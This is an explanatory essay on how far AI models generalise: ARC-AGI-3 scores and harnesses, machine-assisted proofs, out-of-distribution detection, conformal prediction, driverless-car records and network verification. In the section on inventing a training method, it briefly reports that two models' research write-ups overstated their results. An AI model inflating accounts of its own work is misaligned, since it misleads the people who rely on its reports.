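A third failure was harder to spot from the scores. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while acting on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The level happened to be easy enough to complete despite this error. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

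Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had almost the same scores but different weaknesses. Opus 4.7 settled on a theory too early, whereas GPT-5.5 often named the right idea but didn't act on it before moving on to another.

### What the harness remembers

Better harnesses may explain the later rise. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could still see its past moves and its brief notes on them, but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. At one character per cell, that limit leaves room for at most 42 pictures of 4,096 cells each, and some levels take people 50 actions.

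OpenAI kept the private reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, which it calls compaction. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much text, because it no longer had to work out the game again every move. OpenAI tested its own model and reports only the combined effect of the two changes, so we can't tell how much each contributed. But the foundation's own tests on hidden games show a similar pattern.

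Some of the effect may come from distribution shift. OpenAI trains and deploys its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so a harness that deletes this reasoning puts the model in a situation it has rarely encountered. If so, the 13.3% score reflects how the model performs with an unfamiliar harness as well as on unfamiliar games.

The foundation replied that a fair comparison between developers requires a common harness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, one point in dispute is whether the foundation tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface had. For someone choosing a product, the score from the harness that comes with it is more useful.

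Better memory explains much of the gap between the table's two columns, but little of the rise within the first, where the best score with the standard harness went from 0.5% to 81.2% in eight months. Memory and reasoning also seem to substitute for each other to some extent. When the foundation raised Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum, its score with the standard harness rose from 38.6% to 62.7%. With the adapter, Astra already scored 98.4% at medium effort, so more reasoning could add little.

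### Harnesses built for particular games

A harness can preserve the model's own reasoning, but it can also contain a person's knowledge of the games. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a harness that replays human moves and scores 100% on every public game.

It also hired researchers to build more general harnesses while looking at only three public games, and then tried them on the rest. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

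*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that success with such harnesses on games the designers have seen doesn't carry over to new ones. However, neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games that the paper lists as the designers' targets. The result is therefore better evidence that a hand-built strategy can transfer almost perfectly to one new game and be useless in the next. Averaging the two scores would give about 49%, which is far from both.

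Some general ideas from harnesses still work on hidden games. Alexis Fox and colleagues won the contest's paper track with a system that stores everything the model has seen and done and lets the model search that record with code.

### Practice on similar games

A second explanation is that developers trained their models on games like these. Hiding the test games prevents a model from memorising their solutions, but a developer can still generate millions of similar tasks, solve them and train on the successful reasoning. If those tasks cover the genre densely enough, the hidden games are no longer very unfamiliar.

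The foundation believes that this happened, by accident or by design, with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Those puzzles store colours as numbers, and the foundation's test prompt mentioned neither the puzzles' name nor the colour code. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think nevertheless correctly wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. The model must have been trained on a good deal of ARC material. Its use of the code shows familiarity with the format but doesn't establish that its training data included any hidden puzzle.

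The best evidence for ARC-AGI-3 comes from Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5, which was developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 1.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The Decoder reports that its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness, where it scored 43.4, a statistical tie with Kimi K3 and Fable 5. In a Witness puzzle built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

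Ning says this pattern is consistent with training on the genre, but that results on Witness can't establish what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad result may be an isolated regression, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 did make broader gains on Witness, but that they were much smaller. The scoring rule may exaggerate the contrast, because squaring means that halving the number of actions quadruples the score.

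The ARC-AGI-3 competition gives another reason to take this explanation seriously. Tufa Labs won it with a score of 72.56%, using an open-source system that can run offline and so can't call the leading commercial models. A team that concentrates on these games can evidently score well without the strongest general model.

ARC-AGI-2 scores support the same conclusion. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small had nearly equal scores on that test (83.9% and 81.7%) but scored 72.44% and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Skill at finding rules in still pictures is clearly not enough to do well on ARC-AGI-3's games. Sonnet's advantage could come from practice on such games, more general training as an agent, or a better harness, but we can't tell which from the foundation's table.

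### Signs of better reasoning

The third explanation is that the models became better at reasoning in general, which is what the foundation concluded about Opus 5. That model rewrote games in algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections, which the researchers had not seen a model do before. Astra went further and turned each game into a compact symbolic model. It wrote the mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state and plan its moves.

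Such a model helps in the painting game. A player who has written down that one key turns the container by a fixed angle and another pours paint on the side it faces can test a whole plan on paper. This uses no actions, so only the final plan counts towards the score. Opus 4.7 failed to take this step from a local effect to a rule. Planning this way also explains why, with the standard harness, Astra cost less to run at maximum effort (about $26,000) than at medium effort ($48,000), since it finished the games in fewer moves.

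High scores may reflect both better reasoning and practice on similar games. Training a model on thousands of small games may teach it to write symbolic models of anything with fixed rules. The hidden games have new rules, so success on them is generalisation in either case, though how far it extends is an open question. The strongest models now seem able to learn an unfamiliar, turn-based, fully visible game faster than most people. There is much less evidence about tasks with vaguer goals or changing rules.

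The foundation also cautions that ARC-AGI-3 is a limited test in closed environments and that a near-perfect score doesn't prove human-level general intelligence, according to the Japanese technology site ASCII.jp. A perfect score doesn't guarantee a more useful model either. GPT-6.2 Astra is the only model in the table with 100%, but Zvi Mowshowitz, giving one user's opinion in *AI #197*, judged that it had become more intelligent and less useful in many ways. He continued to work mostly with Claude Opus 5.5.

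### Problems whose answers nobody had

Someone knows the answers to any benchmark, so they may have leaked. An open mathematical problem doesn't have this weakness. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. In September of that year, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

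No model can have memorised these proofs, because they did not exist during training. Each step follows from rules and earlier theorems, many of which the models had surely met in training, but the way the steps fitted together was new. The proofs are therefore very strong evidence of compositional generalisation, over chains of steps far longer than those in any of the experiments with letters or family trees. They rule out the view that language models can only reproduce solutions they have seen.

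They are weaker evidence about how much a model can do without people. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end, as Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The credit for the Navier–Stokes proof is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work, according to Live Science (September 2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*

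Mathematics also suits reasoning models unusually well. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that these models succeed where their training covers the subject well and their answers can be checked exactly, and mathematics meets both conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol's results in July were uneven. OpenAI reports that the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem about networks, but even with its memory restored it scored 38.3% on the public games, below the average human tester.

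### How often does an attempt succeed?

A proof shows that a system succeeded once, but not how many attempts failed. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a chance p of success, independent of the others. The chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of producing a correct proof (p = 0.1%), then 10,000 independent attempts (N = 10,000) have a more than 99.99% chance of producing at least one, which the checker would pick out. Live Science reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem. Those agents were not making independent attempts, so the formula doesn't describe that project, but it shows why a famous success is compatible with a very low success rate per attempt.

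The announced proofs are also selected successes. To estimate reliability, we would need to fix a list of problems in advance and count every attempt, including failures. A hospital needs that estimate much more than a mathematician with a proof checker does, because it has no comparable way to check a model's reading of a new chest X-ray.

### Inventing a training method

Machine learning research lies between these cases, since researchers can test an idea by experiment but can't verify it line by line. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

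The percentages are weak evidence of research ability in December 2026, because they come from a single task and stronger models have since come out. The overstated write-ups matter more to anyone relying on such a system. A person had to find the exaggeration here, whereas in mathematics Lean would have rejected a false claim.

Epoch AI also tested two newer models. They did better but still didn't fully solve the task, even though the human method was already in their training data. This makes their shortfall stronger evidence of a limitation, but it also means that their scores can't measure invention. A test of this kind works only until its answer enters the training data, which in this case took less than one generation of models. The ARC Prize Foundation will face the same problem with ARC-AGI-4, which it plans to release in early 2027 to test whether models can come up with new ideas.

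## Can a system tell when it is outside its training data?

A benchmark score measures performance on the benchmark's tasks, but users need to know whether a system can handle the inputs it is getting now. A detector can flag a single unfamiliar input, an estimator can predict accuracy on a batch of new, unlabelled inputs, and conformal prediction can give each answer a guaranteed error rate. All three can work well when the new data differs from the old in the way their designers assumed. Detectors and estimators often fail when new inputs share a spurious cue with the training data, which is also when the model is likely to be confidently wrong.

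### Flagging an unfamiliar input

A detector scores how familiar each input looks and flags the ones that score below a threshold. The simplest score is the model's confidence, the highest probability it gives to any answer. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared confidence with several other scores, including scores based on energy and distance.

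Energy uses the raw outputs z₁ to z_k that a network computes before softmax turns them into probabilities:

energy = −ln(e^z₁ + … + e^z_k).

Familiar inputs tend to produce large raw outputs and therefore low energy. Outputs of 5 and 1 give the first answer a probability of 98.2%, and so do outputs of 1 and −3, because softmax depends only on the difference between the two outputs. The energy is −5.02 for the first pair and −1.02 for the second, so energy can separate two inputs that get the same confidence.

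The Mahalanobis score fits a normal distribution to the network's internal features for each class in the training data. It then measures how far a new input's features lie from the nearest class centre, relative to the distribution's spread in that direction. An input three units from the centre has a distance of 3 if the spread in its direction is 1, but a distance of 1 if the spread is 3.

Developers usually set the threshold so that 95% of held-out familiar cases pass, which fixes the false-alarm rate at about 5%. The miss rate, the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass, depends on inputs the developer hasn't seen.

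Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 X-rays a day, ten of them of a kind absent from training, and its detector wrongly flags about 50 of the familiar ones. If the detector misses 1% of the new kind, it flags nearly all ten, and about one flag in six is correct. If it misses 70%, it flags three, and about one flag in 18 is correct. A stricter threshold that let only 80% of familiar X-rays pass would catch more of the new ones but raise false alarms to about 200 a day.

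### Why shared cues escape detection

Ming, Yin and Li trained networks on Waterbirds photographs in which the background matched the bird 70% of the time. They then tested the detectors on images without these birds. Some were landscapes of land or water, which share the spurious cue. Others, such as pictures of house numbers, did not. The miss rates at the 95% threshold were:

| Score | Landscapes | Other images |
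|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 74.7% | 47.5% |
| Energy | 74.2% | 37.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 69.4% | 0.8% |
| Gram matrices, which compare how features occur together | 58.3% | 0.7% |

Scores that use internal features almost solved the easier problem but still missed most of the landscapes. The networks classified 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds. A network that relies on the background cannot easily distinguish an empty lake from a lake with a duck on it. Ming and colleagues also prove that a network can assign arbitrarily high confidence to inputs of this kind.

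A stronger spurious correlation in training made detection worse. When the background matched the bird 90% of the time instead of 50%, the energy score's miss rate rose from 60% to 74% on landscapes and from about 19% to 51% on the other images. The rise on landscapes is less certain, because results varied by about 12 points between training runs. At 50%, the background carries no information about the bird, yet the energy score still missed 60% of landscapes. Landscapes are therefore hard to detect partly because they resemble the training photographs.

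Broad pretraining doesn't remove the problem. *ICONIC-444* (2026) tested three detectors built on CLIP, the image-text model, on industrial images. Even on an almond task chosen for its simplicity, these detectors generally did worse than specialised ones. CLIP was also worse at classifying the familiar images. The researchers conclude that foundation models can't be a universal solution, because their pretraining covers such specialised images poorly. The results are good evidence about CLIP but weaker evidence about the much larger models of late 2026.

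### When detection is possible at all

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that a detector trained only on familiar data can't, in general, approach the best possible detector if familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap.

Suppose one kind of film makes up 10% of familiar films and 50% of unfamiliar ones. Accepting this kind causes fewer errors than flagging it if fewer than a sixth of incoming films are unfamiliar, and more errors if more than a sixth are. The training data contains only familiar films, so the system can't learn from it what share of incoming films will be unfamiliar.

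Detection can be impossible even when familiar and new inputs do not overlap. An input that lies between two training examples might be a familiar kind that the sample missed, or something new. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved that no algorithm can solve every such problem, regardless of how many examples it gets or what kind of model it uses.

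They also found that detection is possible under some conditions, such as when every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance τ from all familiar ones. The detector can then accept an input only if it lies within τ of a training example. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. But it may need an enormous number of examples. With 20 features that each have ten distinguishable levels, there are 10²⁰ combinations to cover.

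A later paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* by Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), extends the impossibility results to AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Choosing a threshold is therefore not the only difficulty. These are worst-case results, and detectors often do well on images whose content and style clearly differ from the training data. But Fang and colleagues advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

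### Estimating accuracy on a batch

A hospital may want to know how accurate a classifier is on thousands of new films, rather than whether one film is unusual. Thresholded confidence, which Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, estimates this accuracy. The developer first sets a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out films above it equals the classifier's accuracy on them. The share of new films above the same threshold is then the estimate. For example, if the classifier is right on 90% of held-out films, and 90% of them have a confidence above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 78% of the new films exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 78%.

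Another method uses agreement between models. Across models, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data are often related by a straight line, and the rates at which pairs of models agree on the two kinds of data often follow the same line. Counting agreements requires no labels, so a developer can fit the line to agreement rates for many pairs of models, then use it with a model's known accuracy on familiar data to estimate its accuracy on the new data.

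Measuring a model's confidence and checking whether several models agree can both fail badly when the models rely on a spurious cue. In the coloured digits, a model that relies on colour remains 85% confident when the colours are reversed, even though its accuracy is 10%. Other models that rely on colour make the same predictions.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten estimators of model performance on 29 shifted data sets, using 1,444 trained models. It measured the rank correlation between estimated and actual performance. The correlation is 1 if the estimator puts the models in the right order and negative if it tends to reverse the order.

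| New data | Thresholded confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Artificially corrupted photographs (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Newly collected photographs (ImageNetV2) | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Objects from unusual angles (ObjectNet) | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places (Terra Incognita) | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Tumour images from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| Portraits of blond men (CelebA) | 0.39 | 0.16 |
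| Chest X-rays of women who were ill (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.53 |

Earlier studies mostly used artificial corruptions, which are among the easiest shifts. No estimator worked in every case. The one that did best on the chest X-rays measures how well a model separates the classes, and it scored 0.78 there but −0.85 on online comments.

All the patients in the X-ray group were ill, so a model's accuracy on them depends partly on how readily it predicts illness. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the test unfair to estimators that assume stable disease rates. But having only one class doesn't explain all the failures. When they tested five estimators on one class of picture at a time, without a strong spurious cue, the average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79.

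### How large the errors are

Rank correlation helps in choosing between models, but it doesn't show how far an estimate is from the true accuracy. Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025) measured that error in *ALSA*. Estimates from thresholded confidence were off by an average of 0.75 percentage points on ImageNetV2 and 1.27 on a new version of CIFAR-10. On Office-31, which contains images of office objects from three sources, they were off by 41.55 points.

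An estimator can track changes in accuracy almost perfectly and still give the wrong figure. For one graph network that classified research papers from later years, estimates based on thresholded confidence had a correlation of 0.98 with true accuracy but were off by 25 points on average.

Liu and colleagues' method, ALSA, learns which combinations of raw outputs tend to accompany right answers. Its main version reduced the error on Office-31 to 7.77 points, but its error of 3.22 on ImageNetV2 was worse than that of thresholded confidence. They accept that no method can be right under all conditions.

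### Predicting without any new data

Before a system is installed, there may be no new films at all. Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, propose ranking models by how consistently they respond to different films of the same patient:

STAMP = 1 − (average squared difference in output between two films of one patient) / (average squared difference between films of different patients).

For one network, the two averages were 0.0050 and 0.0224, which gives a score of 0.78. A high score means the output depends mostly on who the patient is and little on incidental differences between films, such as posture.

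Mahbub and Biswas scored 44 models on NIH films and compared the scores with the models' performance on four other collections. The rank correlation was between 0.84 and 0.86 on three of them. It was only 0.31 on the fourth, which tests only for pneumonia, but rose to 0.66 when they computed the score from the pneumonia output alone. At worst, the method misplaced three of the 44 models by 20 or 21 places. The method ranks models but doesn't estimate their accuracy, so it has no error in percentage points.

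STAMP's average correlation was 0.715, far above the 0.380 of thresholded confidence, even though the latter had access to the new films. But ranking the models by ordinary AUC on labelled NIH films gave a slightly higher correlation, 0.727. A developer who trained a classifier on those films already has the labels, so STAMP offers little advantage as a replacement for the usual test. It may be useful as a supplement, because its correlation with performance on the Vietnamese collection was still 0.55 after controlling for NIH AUC.

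The formula could also give a high score to a classifier that relies on an irrelevant feature, such as a chest tube. A tube may appear in several consecutive films of one patient but not in other patients' films, so the classifier would respond consistently.

### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the right answer. To get at least 90% coverage with a chest X-ray classifier:

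1. Take 99 diagnosed films that played no part in training.
2. Score each film by 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means a bad prediction.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. For a new film, include every diagnosis whose score would be 0.8 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%.

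If the classifier gives pneumonia a probability of 95%, the set contains only "pneumonia". If it gives 60%, the set contains both "pneumonia" and "clear".

The guarantee requires the new film to be exchangeable with the 99 old ones, meaning that every order of the 100 films is equally probable. The new film's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds even if the classifier is inaccurate, but a poor classifier produces larger sets, and a set that always contains both diagnoses doesn't help anyone choose between them.

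The 90% is an average over patients and over possible calibration sets. Coverage could be 95% for the nine-tenths of patients on wards and 45% for the tenth in the emergency department. Long-run coverage also varies from one calibration set of 99 films to another, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

### What a shift does to the guarantee

Total variation distance limits how much the probability of any event can change, including the event that the set contains the right diagnosis. Coverage can therefore fall by at most that distance. At a distance of 0.2, a 90% guarantee becomes a 70% guarantee.

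The loss of coverage is often smaller, because coverage depends only on the scores. A proof in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the fact that the distance between two distributions of scores can't exceed the distance between the distributions of the data behind them. Two hospitals' films may be easy to tell apart and still produce similar scores, but checking whether the scores are similar requires diagnoses from the new hospital.

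*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives more weight to calibration cases that probably resemble the new one, such as recent films. In the form that *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) writes out,

coverage ≥ 90% − Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of calibration case i and dᵢ is how far swapping it with the new case would change the distribution of the whole data set. Suppose half the calibration films come from an old scanner and have d = 0.4, while the rest come from the current scanner and have d = 0. With equal weights, coverage could fall by about 20 points. Giving the old films zero weight removes the loss but leaves half as many films for calibration. The developer must choose the weights in advance and usually has to guess which films are close.

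### Weighting and optimal transport

The weights can be more precise under covariate shift, when the mix of films changes but the right diagnosis for each film doesn't. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each calibration case by the likelihood ratio, which is how common that kind of case is in the new data relative to the old.

Suppose 93% of the calibration films come from wards and 7% from the emergency department, while the new hospital has equal numbers of each. Emergency films get a weight of 50/7, or about 7.1, and ward films get 50/93, or about 0.54. These weights restore the guarantee if only the proportions of the two kinds of film differ between the calibration set and the new hospital.

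The cost is a less reliable threshold, as *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes. A common estimate of the effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

In this example, 1,000 calibration films count as only about 260. Some theoretical bounds imply a larger reduction. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) considers a case where the ratio is about 21 for one small group and 0.99 for everyone else. Any bound that scales with the largest ratio divides the effective size of the calibration set by about 21, whereas the formula above reduces it by only about a sixth.

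Weighting can't help with a kind of film that is missing from the calibration data, because there are no such films to weight. The developer must also know the likelihood ratio or estimate it, for example with a classifier that tells the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues' network identified the hospital almost perfectly, so if Mount Sinai films were used to calibrate a system for the NIH, nearly all of them would get a weight close to zero.

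Optimal transport, which matches old cases with nearby new ones, doesn't require the two sets of films to overlap. If the matching changes no score by more than 0.05, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 preserves 90% coverage. If a tenth of the scores change by more than that, coverage could fall to 80%. But a film's score depends on its correct diagnosis, so the developer can't use unlabelled films to measure how far the scores have moved and has to assume a limit.

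Optimal transport can also estimate a model's accuracy on new data, by comparing its predictions with the distribution of labels in the training data. This assumes that the proportion of each label changes little. In ODP-Bench, the estimates had a rank correlation of −0.96 with true accuracy on the smallest group in Waterbirds, where every image has the same label, so the method ranked the models in almost exactly the reverse order.

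### The assumption that every method needs

A system can't rule out, from unlabelled films alone, that every diagnosis at a new hospital is reversed. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate at one hospital and 10% accurate at another, and the films at both are identical. Any estimator that uses only old data and unlabelled new films will give the same accuracy for both hospitals, so it will be wrong by at least 40 points at one of them. A detector would find nothing to flag at either hospital, and weighting wouldn't help because the films are equally common at both.

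This example is extreme, but it shows why every method must assume some link between the old data and the new. Confidence thresholding assumes that the relation between confidence and accuracy stays the same. A distance-based detector assumes that unfamiliar inputs lie away from familiar ones. Weighting for covariate shift assumes that the same film would still get the same diagnosis. Nobody can confirm these assumptions from unlabelled films alone.

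A few labels from the new hospital can show how accurate the system is there. With 100 randomly chosen and correctly diagnosed films, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of three points, which is easily small enough to tell the two hospitals apart. The films have to be chosen at random because doctors who check only the ones a detector flags will miss the errors on films that look familiar.

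## What evidence would justify relying on a model in operation?

If a model passes every test, the number of trials determines how tightly we can bound its failure rate, and the bound holds only for conditions like those in the test. Rare, serious failures would take too many trials to rule out, so developers also restrict where a system is used, prove properties of it, monitor it, check its answers, or release it gradually. Each of these measures can reduce the testing needed but adds an assumption that someone has to justify.

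### What a clean record shows

Suppose a classifier reads n independently drawn X-ray films without a serious error. If its true rate of serious errors is p, the probability of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For 300 films, the upper limit is about 1% if there are no serious errors and about 1.6% if there is one.

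The rule assumes independent trials and a fixed system. Three hundred films from 30 patients count as fewer than 300 independent trials. If the developer corrects the model after a failure, the count has to start again, since the earlier trials tested a different model.

If use differs from testing, we have to add the total variation distance between the two distributions:

failure rate in use ≤ 3/n + TV.

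At a distance of 0.05, 300 clean trials give a limit of 6%. Ten times as many trials lower it only to 5.1%.

### How far driverless cars have got

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to road deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this, and any death would increase the distance required. If the cars had the same death rate as human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths expected over that distance.

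The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the RAND figure. But the record includes at least one death. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car, according to the tucson.com article *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. One death in 271.3 million miles gives an upper limit of about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate. The comparison is rough because the count ignores fault and the RAND benchmark covers all American roads. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths.

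Injuries are more common, so the evidence on them is much better. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three crashes instead of 58. Even if Waymo had been lucky and nine crashes were typical, the reduction would still be 84%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body funded by insurers, has independently checked part of this record in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The researchers counted only the crashes they judged an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. On that basis, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than people, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher,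 on a small sample. IIHS could make this comparison only for Waymo, because companies must report their crashes but not their mileage.

Both comparisons use an average for human drivers that includes drunk and tired ones. Waymo's figures leave out freeways and pool every software version since the service began, so they describe a series of systems rather than the current one. Speed may also affect the comparison. Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS data happened on streets with limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo adjusts its benchmark for the parts of each city it drives in, which partly corrects for these differences.

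The record is strong evidence that these cars injure fewer people on the streets of these cities. It is much weaker evidence about a city with snow, because Waymo's miles and benchmarks include hardly any driving in such cities. The formula for shift doesn't help here, because the failure rates are so small. If one mile in a million were of a new kind on which the car always killed someone, the total variation distance would be only 0.000001, but the death rate would be at least 100 per 100 million miles.

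### Unreliable parts in a reliable system

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), by an expert committee of the US National Academies, compares the accuracy of machine learning with the reliability that safety-critical systems need. A leading image classifier gets 97.0% of ImageNet photographs right when allowed five guesses at each, whereas a common requirement for safety-critical systems is an error rate of one in a billion. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion trials without an error. The comparison is loose, since engineers usually state such requirements per hour of operation and most misread photographs would harm nobody. Still, the exact figures don't affect the committee's conclusion that existing machine-learning methods can't close the gap alone, so engineers have to design systems that stay safe when the learned part is wrong.

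### Narrowing the operating conditions

The easiest safeguard is to use the system in fewer situations. A developer states the operating conditions, such as certain streets, scanners or age groups, and tests the system within them. In May 2026, Waymo narrowed its operating conditions after deployment, pausing its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities because of problems around construction sites.

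Suppose a car has completed 300 trips in clear weather without a failure, and 5% of trips in use would be in fog. The upper limit on the failure rate is 6%. If the operator forbids driving in fog, the limit falls to 1%. But if the car fails to detect the fog on a fifth of foggy trips, about 1% of the remaining trips are still in fog, and the limit is about 2%.

Narrowing the conditions of use therefore makes the test record relevant, provided that the stated conditions include everything that matters and are reliably enforced. Fog is an easy condition to list, but others are easy to miss. In the case of the classifiers that had learned to recognise hospitals, the new hospital's images would have fit any sensible description of "adult chest X-rays". The National Academies note that detecting unfamiliar conditions relies on assuming that the training data already varies in all the important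 ways that new cases will, which nobody can check before deployment.

### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification covers a whole region of inputs, while a test covers one input at a time. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) defines the problem as deciding, for a network f, a set of inputs X and a property ψ, whether ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in X. A verifier either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists. The most studied property is local robustness, which means that the network gives the same, correct answer to every input within a distance ε of a given example.

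The leading verifiers calculate limits on each layer's outputs from limits on its inputs. For example, a tiny network might compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. We want to prove that the output stays below 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the simplest limit on the sum is 2, which is too loose. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If x is zero or positive, the second term is zero and the sum is at most 1. If x is negative, the first term is zero and the sum is again at most 1. The output therefore stays below 1.5 in both cases, which completes the proof.

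Splitting also makes verification slow. Fifty neurons that could each be on or off allow up to 2⁵⁰ cases, or about a million billion. Good tools avoid most of them by calculating tighter limits first.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) shows what current verification tools can handle. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The entrants proposed many of the problems and voted on which to include, so this isn't a success rate for networks in general.

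The networks varied widely in size. One that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions has five inputs and 13,000 parameters. The largest, an image network called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, although some of its problems change only a single pixel. The two vision transformers that classify photographs have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and a language model such as Llama 3 70B is nearly a million times as large. For text, the competition used networks of about 4,000 parameters that classify sentences after a language model has turned them into numbers, but nobody verified the language model itself.

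The regions are often very small. For the vision transformers, each colour value could change by one step out of 255. Another set of problems moves a camera by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Larger regions are harder, as the figures for networks specially trained to be verifiable show:

| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Ordinary accuracy | Right, and provably so under small changes |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of up to 2 steps in 255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
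| Changes of up to 8 steps in 255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

A proof has an advantage over a test because it holds for any distribution of inputs within the region, so it needs no term for distribution shift. However, a region around one film from Mount Sinai contains no film from the NIH. A hospital could verify a region around each new film, but this would show only that the model's answer is stable, not that it is correct.

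Proofs about larger regions need a property that someone can write down. This is possible for the aircraft network, whose inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, but nobody has a formula for "shows pneumonia". One set of competition problems uses a second network, which generates distorted digits, in place of a formula. The task is to prove that the classifier reads all of these digits correctly. Such a proof covers a realistic kind of shift, but only as well as the second network represents it.

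The verifiers can also be wrong. α,β-CROWN had one result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the tool in fourth place had 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its makers wrote it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require tools to produce a proof that others can check.

### A monitor and a safe fallback

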